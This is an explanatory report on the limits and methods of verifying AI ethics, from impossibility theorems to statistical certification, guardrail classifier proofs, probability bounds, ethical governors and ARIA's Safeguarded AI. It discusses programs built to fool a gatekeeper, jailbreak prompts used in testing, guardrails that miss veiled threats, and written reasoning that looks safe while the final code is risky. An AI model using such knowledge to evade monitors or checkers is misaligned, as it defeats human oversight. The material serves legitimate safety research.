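| Rule | Can a rulebook identify every violation? | Can a rulebook identify every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The gatekeeper can show that a program opens the safe by running it until it does. Running a program can't in general show that it will never open the safe, because it might do so at the next step. Similarly, two reports that have matched so far may still diverge, and if one has stopped growing, its program may have finished or may just be slow. A program that has answered every request so far may also fail to answer a later one.

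Pérez-Acle notes that a duty to act, such as the inaction clause in Asimov's first law, is harder to certify than a prohibition. Bremner and colleagues had still verified their robot's version of that duty, because they only had to check one program's choice among a few tasks.

The proof also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook does not approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never approve this program, because approval would make it open the safe. The search never succeeds and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe but not approved. In Pérez-Acle's demonstrations, the program was less than a thousand characters longer than the rulebook's own code.

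A time limit makes all three rules checkable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no gatekeeper can always be right and always finish sooner than that. A program can get the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and do the opposite, so any verdict that arrives in time for the program to act on it is wrong. In a simulation, Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of several gatekeepers. One gatekeeper that ran programs for half the time limit was wrong about the program written for it at every limit he tried, while one that used the full time was always right.

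Programs like these are unusual. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6% of them were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while a 128-step test missed none at any length. Random programs are not a realistic sample of what a language model writes, and a hostile user could ask for a program designed to fool the gatekeeper. Still, the simulation shows that the impossibility comes from rare, specially constructed cases.

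Pérez-Acle also proves when a less demanding gatekeeper is possible. It must approve every program it is required to allow and none it is required to refuse, but it may decide either way on the rest. For Agarwal's classifier, suppose the gatekeeper must approve every θ up to 0.04, may approve or refuse any θ above that up to 0.05, and must refuse everything higher. With this margin, the single query x = 0.05 is enough to meet the requirement, because the one classifier it misjudged under the exact requirement is now one the gatekeeper may refuse.

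Rules can also be easier to check if they refer to an observable event. The rule "The program records its request in a log before it writes any file" is settled as soon as the entry appears, and nothing the program does later can change that. This approach doesn't help with a requirement such as "never deceive the user", because no single event shows that the program has complied.

### Which form of the objection do the theorems support?

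These theorems show that no single procedure can correctly judge every program, or quickly judge every network. They don't rule out a proof about a particular learned system, so they don't establish the verifiability objection's claim that learned ethics can't be verified even in principle. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas could check their drone's policy because they had one policy, a finite model and a precise requirement.

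The theorems do support the practical claim that nobody verifies machine ethics in large systems. The hard cases grow exponentially harder with network size, so faster computers alone will not let today's tools verify every large network. Researchers will have to restrict the requirement, the range of inputs or the design of the model. Großmann's title is more pessimistic, but Großmann accepts in the text that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable, and concludes that nobody has a general guarantee for open-ended use.

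A system without an exact proof might still fail rarely enough for its purpose, so whether people should rely on it is a separate question. Großmann's warning about scale applies here, because a model that wrote the threatening letter to the aunt 68 times in a million, as in the earlier calculation, would produce about 680 threats in ten million such requests. A much lower rate might be acceptable, and the theorems about exact proofs don't rule out finding good evidence that a model has such a rate.

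Agarwal, Melo and colleagues, and Pérez-Acle all assume that somebody has already written the ethical requirement in a formal language. Großmann doubts that anyone can do this for human values in general, because people disagree about them, their values change, and AI systems may change what people value. This is a stronger reason to doubt that anyone will prove a language model ethical than Rice's theorem or NP-completeness, but it is also a difficulty for hand-written ethics.

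## What can be guaranteed about a language model today?

Most guarantees published so far for language models bound how often a model fails, either over a stated mix of prompts or in response to a single prompt. For example, a developer may be able to show that a model rarely writes threatening letters, even if they can't prove that it never does.

### Counting failures

Suppose a company draws 3,000 prompts at random from those its users send, runs the model on each and finds no threats in the responses. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, after n independent trials without a failure, it can claim with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

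This statistical guarantee works for a model of any size, and the tester doesn't need to see the parameters. But to support a failure rate below one in a billion, the company would need about three billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one per second. A thousand copies of the model could finish in five weeks, but somebody would still have to judge three billion answers. The bound doubles if the judge overlooks half of all threats at random, and it doesn't cover veiled threats if the judge never recognises them.

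The bound is also valid only for the mix of prompts used in the trials. Suppose 1% of prompts are attempts to trick the model, which fails on 2% of those and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.02%, so 3,000 trials will probably show no failures. If a trick then spreads online and half of all prompts become hostile, the failure rate rises to 1%, ten times the bound, although nobody has changed the model.

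More trials of the same kind would not solve this. Like the auditor who never types the secret password, the company can't tell apart two models that behave alike under its tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states this limit in general terms. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies whether a model that does well on a sample of requirements will also do well on others, and acknowledges that all its guarantees depend on the distribution chosen for the sample.

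### Preference training with a safety test

A developer can build a statistical test into training. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) set out the Seldonian framework, in which a user states a constraint on a system's behaviour and the learning algorithm has to satisfy it with high probability. The algorithm returns a solution only if it has enough evidence that the constraint holds. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this is attractive because users can set a maximum probability of harm, such as 5%, instead of tuning abstract penalties.

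Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this framework to RLHF. They train a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and, on a separate set of comparisons, a cost model to score how harmful it is. They then train a candidate language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost, plus a margin, below a threshold.

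The candidate next has to pass a test on prompts that the developers set aside beforehand. They calculate an upper bound on its average cost:

average cost + t × s / √m

Here m is the number of prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound is no higher than the threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developers can go back to an earlier model.

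Suppose the threshold is 0 and the candidate's answers to 4,000 prompts have an average cost of −0.5, with a standard deviation of 10. For 90% confidence, t is about 1.28, so the bound is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 and the candidate passes. With an average cost of −0.1, the bound would be +0.1 and the candidate would fail, because its negative average might be due to luck.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that a run of the algorithm has at most a chosen probability, such as 10%, of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold. The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent and that their average cost follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large samples. For the guarantee to hold after release, users must also send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

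The theorem limits how often a run returns an unsafe model, but not what share of the returned models are unsafe. If every candidate in 100 runs were unsafe, about ten might pass by luck and be returned. The theorem allows this, even though all ten would be unsafe.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the algorithm never returned a version that failed the constraint. By the calculation above, 30 clean trials support a failure rate below about 9.5%, just within the 10% that the researchers allowed. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. The researchers also compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the final test, at five thresholds. Their method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they ran each comparison only once.

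All of this concerns the cost model's scores, whose zero point is as arbitrary as that of rewards. Lowering every cost by the same large amount would therefore let almost any candidate pass. Safe RLHF helps give zero a meaning by adding training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless ones down. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. It is unclear what a model below their threshold has achieved until somebody reads the answers on either side of it.

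*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* analyses a broad family of such methods within one proof framework and finds a more general problem with learned evaluators. The proofs require independent evidence, but inferred feedback and learned evaluators can introduce dependencies, so a system may appear certified while it violates its constraints. For example, a cost model that has learned to treat polite letters as harmless will make the same mistake about every polite threat in the test, so 4,000 scores are not 4,000 independent pieces of evidence about harm. The paper also derives conditions under which a certificate is valid again.

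A Seldonian algorithm is also of limited use to someone who buys a finished model. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that such an algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a model that somebody else has trained. A hospital could still run the algorithm's final test on a licensed model, but the test would not make a failing model safer.

### Families of prompts

A company rarely knows exactly which mix of prompts its users will send. In *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the tester instead defines the mix in a short program, using a language designed for the purpose. Lumos draws prompts independently from this mix, runs the model on them and calculates a confidence interval for the rate of acceptable answers.

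One property that researchers have certified this way is counterfactual fairness, which means that an answer should not change unfairly when only a detail such as a person's gender changes. Suppose a program generates 200,000 prompts by combining the template "Write a reference for [name], a [job]" with 40 names, 50 jobs and 100 jailbreaks, which are texts intended to defeat a model's safety training. The tester draws 300 prompts at random and compares each answer with the answer for someone of another gender. If none of the 300 pairs differs unfairly, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the 200,000 prompts produce an unfair difference. Up to 2,000 prompts could still do so, and the result doesn't cover requests that a manager words in her own way.

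Lumos represents a family as a graph, so it can describe whole conversations. In a specification by Wang and colleagues, each node is a question likely to provoke a harmful answer, and lines connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, and the model fails if any of its answers is harmful. Because each trial is a complete conversation, this partly addresses Ramnauth and colleagues' point that failures can build up over several turns.

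A certificate can also establish that a model behaves badly, which is useful to a regulator. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, as an adviser to a self-driving car. They found that it gives incorrect and unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90% for right turns in rainy weather. In the same tests, another model, Llava, advised a car to drive ahead despite dangerously close road barriers.

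Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification is the strongest guarantee possible in real deployments, because tools that analyse a network's parameters don't scale to large models. They add that large companies have already adopted statistical certification for evaluation. Their argument is convincing for models that outsiders can only send prompts to. Someone with access to a model's internals can prove more, but so far only about a small part of the model's behaviour.

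### The last layer of a guardrail classifier

Many companies put a guardrail classifier in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that such classifiers catch every prompt in a region of harmful ones. They trained three classifiers, two based on the small models BERT and GPT-2 and one on Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

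Each classifier turns a prompt into a long list of numbers. Its last layer multiplies the numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues verify only this last layer. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier, drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers and checked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold.

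The lowest score in the box is easy to calculate because it must be at a corner. Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1. In the box, the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1.5. The lowest weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which the last layer converts into a score of 0.62. Every point in the box therefore passes the threshold of 0.48 that the researchers used for BERT, but some points fail the 0.80 threshold they used for Llama.

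None of the real boxes passed for any of the three classifiers, even when many small boxes replaced one large one. Some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes were misclassified, with scores between 0.002 and 0.07, and a box that contains a misclassified prompt is certain to fail. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would therefore have been enough to show that no guarantee was possible.

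The researchers then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same lists of numbers, and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would block. They used two thresholds, one that best balanced the two kinds of error on 200 test prompts and a cautious one low enough to catch every toxic test prompt. The counts of harmless prompts below are calculated from the precision they report.

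| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced threshold** | | | |
| Toxic test prompts blocked, of 100 | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Harmless test prompts blocked, of 100 | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Share of the fitted distribution blocked | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| **Cautious threshold** | | | |
| Toxic test prompts blocked, of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless test prompts blocked, of 100 | 59 | 83 | 3 |
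| Share of the fitted distribution blocked | 100% | 98% | 80% |

BERT has a perfect share at the cautious threshold, but it also blocks most harmless prompts there. GPT-2 is the weakest classifier on the test prompts, yet it has the highest share at the balanced threshold. The share depends on how well the bell shapes fit, so it is a poor guide to which classifier a company should buy.

Llama was the best classifier on the test but the hardest to give a useful specification for. Its representations of toxic prompts are widely spread, while those of BERT and GPT-2 are fairly close together. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23 of 100 new ones, so even if the box had passed verification, the proof would have missed most new toxic prompts.

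Kezins and colleagues list other limits. The certificates don't cover kinds of harm absent from the 10,000 prompts, such as privacy violations. Nobody can turn a failing point in a box back into a prompt. The proof also takes as given all the layers before the last one, where the classifier has to interpret the prompt.

### Adding up the possible answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, so in principle one can add up the probabilities of all the bad ones. There are far too many answers to list, but several teams have found ways to list the ones that matter most.

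Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat each partial answer as a state and use Storm, the model checker that also verified the drone's policy. From each state they follow only the most likely tokens, stopping when these reach a set share of the probability or a maximum number. All other tokens lead to a single dead-end state. A simple program labels each state, for instance by counting words for men and women.

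After the opening "The player won because", Mistral-7B's next five tokens have a calculated 3.65% probability of leaning male and a 0.3% probability of leaning female. Building and checking the male case took about 13 hours. Given the first words of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of continuing with text close to the original, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

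These figures are exact for the tokens the search follows, but the search can leave out much of the total probability. In the Mistral case, it followed at least 80% of the probability at each step, unless it reached its limit of 15 tokens first. After five steps, it may have followed as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total, and less if it hit the limit. The true probability of a male lean could therefore be much higher than 3.65%, and a result of zero would not rule one out. Letting the search follow more tokens in a two-token test of Gemma-2B raised the result from 0.4% to 0.5%. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "contestant" also changed the result considerably, so a figure for one prompt may not hold for a close rewording.

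Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a minimum probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a prompt. To find harmful answers, they compare the network's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless answers to the prompt, and use the difference to steer the model towards harm. They then add up the probabilities that the original, unsteered model would write each harmful answer they found. If they found three different threatening letters with probabilities of 20, 15 and 10 in a million, the probability of the model writing a threat would be at least 45 in a million. This minimum is correct even if the steering works badly, because any harmful answers the search misses would only raise the total.

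The method is useful where random trials fail. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, and saw no harmful answers, so sampling gave a minimum of zero. A search that finds even one harmful answer gives a better minimum and an example that developers can train against. But the search can never show that a model is safe. The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, which is doubtful when an answer quotes a threat and then explains why sending it would be a crime.

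*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both a minimum and a maximum for the probability that a model's answer passes a check. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer and sends each finished one to a checker. Suppose the finished answers that pass have a total probability of 60%, those that fail have 25%, and the other 15% is unresolved. The probability that an answer passes is then between 60%, if all the unresolved answers fail, and 75%, if they all pass. These bounds need no confidence level because they are calculated from the model's own probabilities.

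Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the model's answer has at least a 90% chance of passing a check, and risky otherwise. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. For toxicity, each prompt asked the model to continue a provocative text under hostile instructions, and Detoxify, a program that scores toxicity, checked the answers.

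| Model | Proved safe | Proved risky | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74 | 93 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 262 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 281 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 279 | 20 |

The 142 prompts in the top row are among the few positive results in this literature. They show that it is possible to prove something reassuring about a general-purpose language model's answers in about two minutes per prompt. But "safe" allows up to one toxic answer in ten. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the verifier stopped once every unfinished answer had a probability of 0.001 or less. A threat that the model writes 68 times in a million would normally remain unresolved.

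The bounds can also support claims about families of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random for each task and counted how many they could prove risky. In a test of whether models reveal email addresses from Enron's archive, at least 42% of the prompts in the family were risky for every model, with 95% confidence. Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with the same verifier and found that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. The two percentages measure slightly different things over separately defined families, so neither is a fixed property of a model.

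Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one hope is that people can check a model by reading this reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues took cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security checker, so an inspector who read only the reasoning would have approved them. They then bounded the probability that the final code would pass. They found that 22% of these cases were provably risky for one model and 49% for another.

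### Proofs about very small transformers

The methods above either treat the network only as a source of answers or analyze its last layer and take the rest as given. A few researchers have tried to prove how an entire transformer behaves by first using mechanistic interpretability to work out what its parts do.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used single-layer transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. One can prove such a network's accuracy by running it on every list, but with 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are already 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists to run. Suppose researchers discover that the network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it. Roughly speaking, they can then check that attention favours the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs by a wide enough margin, and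 that copying works for each of the 64 numbers. The accuracy over all lists follows from these much shorter checks.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes a network's parameters and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. More faithful explanations give higher minimums and shorter proofs, so the method also shows how good an explanation is.

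The main obstacle is that explanations of real networks leave out many small irregularities that follow no known pattern. A proof has to assume that each of them does the greatest possible harm, and these assumptions add up, much as the ranges in bound propagation widen from layer to layer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that researchers may have to give up worst-case guarantees and settle for estimates of typical behaviour. The networks it studied also lacked the feedforward layers that ordinary language models have, so the method is far from being applicable to a chatbot.

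### Which of these guarantees concern ethics?

| Guarantee | Property | Inputs | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | Failure rate below a bound | The mix of prompts tested | Independent trials, an unchanged mix, a reliable judge | Below 0.1% after 3,000 clean trials |
| Constrained preference training (Chittepu and colleagues) | Average cost below a threshold | The mix of prompts in the safety test | As above, a roughly normal average, and a sound cost model | No unsafe model in 30 trials |
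| Certified families of prompts (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Rate of acceptable answers | Prompts that a program generates | Independent draws, a reliable judge | Qwen-VL at least 90% unsafe for right turns in rain |
| Verified guardrail (Kezins and colleagues) | Last layer scores a region as toxic | Regions built from 10,000 toxic prompts | A region that matches the harm, and the rest of the network | No box passed; 55% to 90% of fitted distributions blocked at the balanced threshold |
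| Model checking of outputs (Gross and colleagues) | Probability of a labelled kind of text | One prompt, 2 to 10 tokens of output | Unlikely tokens left out | Mistral-7B leans male 3.65%, female 0.3% |
| Minimum probability of harm (Nazeri and colleagues) | Harm at least this probable | One prompt | The model's probabilities, a harm checker | Minimums above zero for very rare harms |
| Two-sided bounds (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Range for the probability of passing a checker | One prompt, up to 32 tokens of output | The model's probabilities, temperature 1, a checker | 0 to 142 of 300 toxicity prompts proved safe |
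| Proofs from internals (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*) | Minimum accuracy | Short lists of numbers | A one-layer network and a good explanation of it | Shorter proofs than trying every list |

Counterfactual fairness comes closest to an ethical requirement, because people object to unequal treatment itself. It is also easier to specify than most moral properties. The tester compares two answers and doesn't have to define a good reference letter, although somebody still has to decide which differences are unfair. The tests on email addresses are also close to an ethical concern. They check for 3,294 particular addresses, and revealing any of these breaches someone's privacy, but the list covers a tiny part of what people want to keep private.

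The guarantees about toxicity concern a classifier's score. A toxicity checker might well pass a letter containing the sentence "It would be a shame if nobody could visit you this winter", which has no abusive word but could terrify an elderly aunt. The word counts are further removed from ethics, since a sentence about a male player isn't wrong in itself, and the counts would matter only as part of a larger pattern. The cost model's average is a prediction of what annotators would call harmful, and finding the largest number in a list has no ethical content.

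Wadhwa and colleagues defend their use of such checkers by pointing out that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same ones. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers benchmarks, but it does not show how closely a checker's score tracks actual harm.

People could measure part of that gap. Suppose a verifier proves that a checker flags at most 1% of a model's answers to a prompt. People then read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find none harmful. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.1% of unflagged answers are harmful, so the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt at most about 1.1% of the time. This is a bound on harm itself, but it is only statistical and depends on the readers' judgment.

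## Can a verified checker judge a language model's actions?

A developer who can't verify a language model can still verify a small program that controls which of the model's proposed answers or actions go ahead. Arkin's ethical governor did this for weapons, and shields do it for reinforcement learners. As with a shield, a proof about such a checker holds for any model connected to it.

### Formal Raising

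Drechsler and Plump develop this idea for language models under the name Formal Raising. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested building a child-like machine and educating it instead of programming an adult mind. Aydin and colleagues recently revived his suggestion as "model raising", which introduces values from the first stage of a language model's training. Drechsler and Plump want some of those values in a form that a computer can check.

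Their ethical model is a list of triples (Pᵢ, πᵢ, hᵢ). Pᵢ is a property such as truthfulness, πᵢ is its priority, and hᵢ records whether it is a hard rule. Each property has a violation predicate vᵢ(a), which equals 1 if the action a violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. They give this list as an illustration:

| Property | Priority |
|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 |
| Avoiding serious harm | 90 |
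| Non-discrimination | 80, and a hard rule |
| Respect for autonomy | 70 |
| Non-manipulation | 60 |
| Truthfulness | 50 |
| Privacy | 40 |
| Keeping commitments | 30 |

To compare two actions, the program checks the hard rules first. If only one action breaks a hard rule, the other wins. Otherwise, the program ranks them the way ETHAN ranked the aircraft's plans. It finds the highest priority level where the actions have different numbers of violations, and the action with fewer violations at that level wins, however severe each violation is. The priority numbers only set the order, so a priority of 100 is not twice as important as 50.

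In Drechsler and Plump's main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. A truthful answer would endanger that person's life, which is a level 100 violation. A false answer protects the person but violates truthfulness, which is a level 50 violation. The two answers first differ at level 100, so the program chooses the lie. Nobody had to write "lying is allowed when it saves a life", because the exception follows from the order of the two properties. The program still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness, so people can see it.

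The verdict also depends on which answers the model proposes. If refusing to answer would neither endanger nor deceive anyone, a refusal would rank above the other two answers, but the program can't add it to the model's list.

Protection of life has the highest priority in the table but is not a hard rule, while non-discrimination is. A non-discriminatory action that lets somebody die therefore ranks above a discriminatory one that saves a life. In Drechsler and Plump's example, the non-discriminatory action causes only a minor inconvenience, so few readers would object to the result. They don't present the list as ethically correct, but anyone who adopted it would need to test it on harder scenarios, as Dennis and Fisher recommend.

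If two actions have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports that the ethical model ranks neither above the other. The developers can then have a person choose, add a property, or use a non-ethical criterion such as cost. Drechsler and Plump reject a hidden tie-breaker because it would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

### What exists so far

Drechsler and Plump programmed the comparison in C and worked through several examples. They don't prove anything about the program, though a proof would be easy. The printed version describes each action by six yes-or-no facts, which allows 2⁶ = 64 descriptions and 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of actions. A computer could try every pair in well under a second and confirm, for instance, that the program never prefers an action that endangers life to one that neither endangers life nor breaks a hard rule.

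The "raising" is only an outline. Developers could turn the program's verdicts into training examples, build the properties into the training objective, or use conflicts and ties as harder lessons. Drechsler and Plump report no experiments with any of these methods. They want the properties to shape a model's development rather than become "another post-hoc governor", but so far they have built only a governor. A model would also learn from the program's verdicts much as it learns from annotators' comparisons, so the training would discourage violations without ruling them out.

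### Who decides that a sentence manipulates?

The C program checks whether a model's answer is a deliberate lie by looking up an entry marked true or false. It doesn't read the answer, so something else has to fill in that entry. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this in an example about an assistant that could either use misleading emotional pressure or present the facts and leave the decision to the user. The program ranks the second option higher only because somebody has already labelled the first as manipulative.

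A wrong label can produce a wrong verdict even if the program is proved correct. For example, a man asks a language model for a letter to persuade his aunt to change her will, and the model proposes two. In letter A, he remarks that it would be a shame if nobody could visit her this winter. In letter B, he gives his reasons and leaves the decision to her, but mentions his brother's debts, which his brother told him about in confidence.

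| | Letter A violates | Letter B violates | The program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | autonomy (70), non-manipulation (60) | privacy (40) | B |
| Labels that miss the veiled threat | nothing | privacy (40) | A |

In both rows the program follows its order of priorities exactly, so any theorem about the comparison still holds, even though the aunt receives a threat in the second row.

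The verified aircraft had a similar weakness, since it would land among people if its planner failed to report them. But a camera can detect people in a field, while whether a letter contains a threat depends on what its words mean to its reader. Lists of forbidden words are too crude to detect such threats, and people can't read millions of conversations as they happen, so developers usually use another learned model for the labelling.

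The guarantee for the whole system is then no better than the guarantee for the labeller, which is usually statistical. If a model writes a threatening letter 68 times in a million and the labeller misses one threat in twenty, about 3.4 threats in a million get through. This large improvement comes from the labeller's accuracy. The proof adds only that the checker will act on the labels it receives. The calculation assumes that the labeller is equally likely to catch every threat the model writes. If both networks learned from similar data, the labeller may well miss the same veiled threats that the model's training failed to discourage.

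Developers can make the labeller more cautious by having it treat every doubtful sentence as a violation. It then misses fewer threats but blocks more harmless letters, as happened with the guardrail classifiers that Kezins and colleagues tested at a cautious threshold.

### Keeping a conversation within bounds

Ramnauth and colleagues adapt methods from robotics to whole conversations. The state s contains the conversation so far and anything else that affects what happens next. The system takes an action a, such as a reply, and the next state is f(s, a, ξ), where ξ is whatever the designers can't control, including the user's response. The designers choose a safe set of states. An action is admissible if f(s, a, ξ) is in the safe set for every possible ξ.

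If a conversation starts in the safe set and every reply is admissible, it never leaves the set. The same argument applied to the oven's controller, where every rule led from one safe state to another. It also requires every safe state to have at least one admissible reply, since otherwise the system could reach a state where it has no acceptable reply to give.

Nobody knows f or the safe set exactly for real conversations, so Ramnauth and colleagues built an approximation called the Grounded Observer. A language model drafts a reply, other programs score it, and the observer compares the scores with a set of rules. The observer then releases the reply, requests another, or uses a fixed fallback.

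One of their examples is a rule that a reply must have an empathy score of at least 0.50 whenever the user's estimated frustration is above a threshold. In the example, the user's frustration is 0.82, so the rule applies. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29, and the observer rejects it. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.05 but fails with a tolerance of 0.01. Designers can set a strict tolerance for harmful content and a looser one for style.

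An engineer could easily verify these comparisons, but the scores depend on programs that interpret language. If a user is frustrated but polite, the estimate might be 0.3. The rule would then not apply, and nothing would indicate a problem. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can fail silently in this way and claim no absolute guarantee.

They have used the design in a small-talk agent, a home robot that helps autistic adults practise small talk, and a robot for school rooms where upset children calm down. They present these as demonstrations, not as proof that the observer outperforms other methods.

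The deployments also suggest ways of avoiding the hardest labels. The home robot skipped a practice session when its camera detected several people and its microphone picked up what seemed to be a live conversation rather than a television. Detecting people is still a learned skill, but it is easier to test than detecting empathy. In the school, templates supplied the content of the activities, and the observer mainly controlled timing. If a robot uses only prepared sentences, people can judge each one in advance. Someone or something must still judge the situation, because a playful question that suits a calm child may upset an overwhelmed one. The robot also loses the open-ended conversation that makes language models useful.

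### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known general plan for verifying AI systems from the outside has the same difficulty with language. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to that world model

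If the verifier can show that each output satisfies the specification, nobody has to understand how the AI system produced it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. At level 4, the rules are written in logic, but neural networks determine whether concepts such as "person" apply. Formal Raising with a learned labeller would fit level 4. This improves on level 2 because people can inspect and verify how the rules combine, but a network must still detect manipulation.

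Their own example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. "Harm" also has disputed borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgments in ordinary situations but stop matching once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

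One of their answers is to specify safety for the whole system. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian, even though nobody can write a formula that recognises a pedestrian from the pixels of an image. This works well for physical harm but helps less with a letter that frightens somebody, because that harm still depends on what the words mean to the reader.

Another answer is to include the world model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same calculation can cover labelling errors. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Using more than one labeller can lower the error rate. Two labellers that each miss one violation in a hundred would together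 miss one in ten thousand, but only if their mistakes are independent.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has supported this kind of work since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA later stopped the part that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

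Nora Ammann, the current director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that £18 million has moved from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In the interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. This is a sensible place to start because network traffic is far easier to specify than harmful advice, but success there would be little evidence that anyone can verify moral judgments about language.

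The tools may still make checkers easier to build. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes "vericoding", in which an AI system writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Reported success rates were 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. This method would suit a comparison program like Drechsler and Plump's, because the program's requirements are exact.

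### Answers that come with a proof

A checker's work is easier if the model must supply the evidence. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a predicate φ(x, y), where x is a set of signed inputs and y is the AI's answer. A computer must always be able to determine whether φ(x, y) = 1. The AI returns its answer with a formal proof that φ(x, y) = 1, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer.

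If a tax is 20% of income above £10,000, the correct tax on a signed income of £30,000 is £4,000, and a model can prove it. If the model answers £3,000, it can't produce a valid proof, however persuasive its explanation sounds. The user also records a cryptographic commitment to the question, answer, proof and time in a ledger that nobody can later alter, so an auditor can establish what the user relied on. Avni and colleagues have working examples for tax, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

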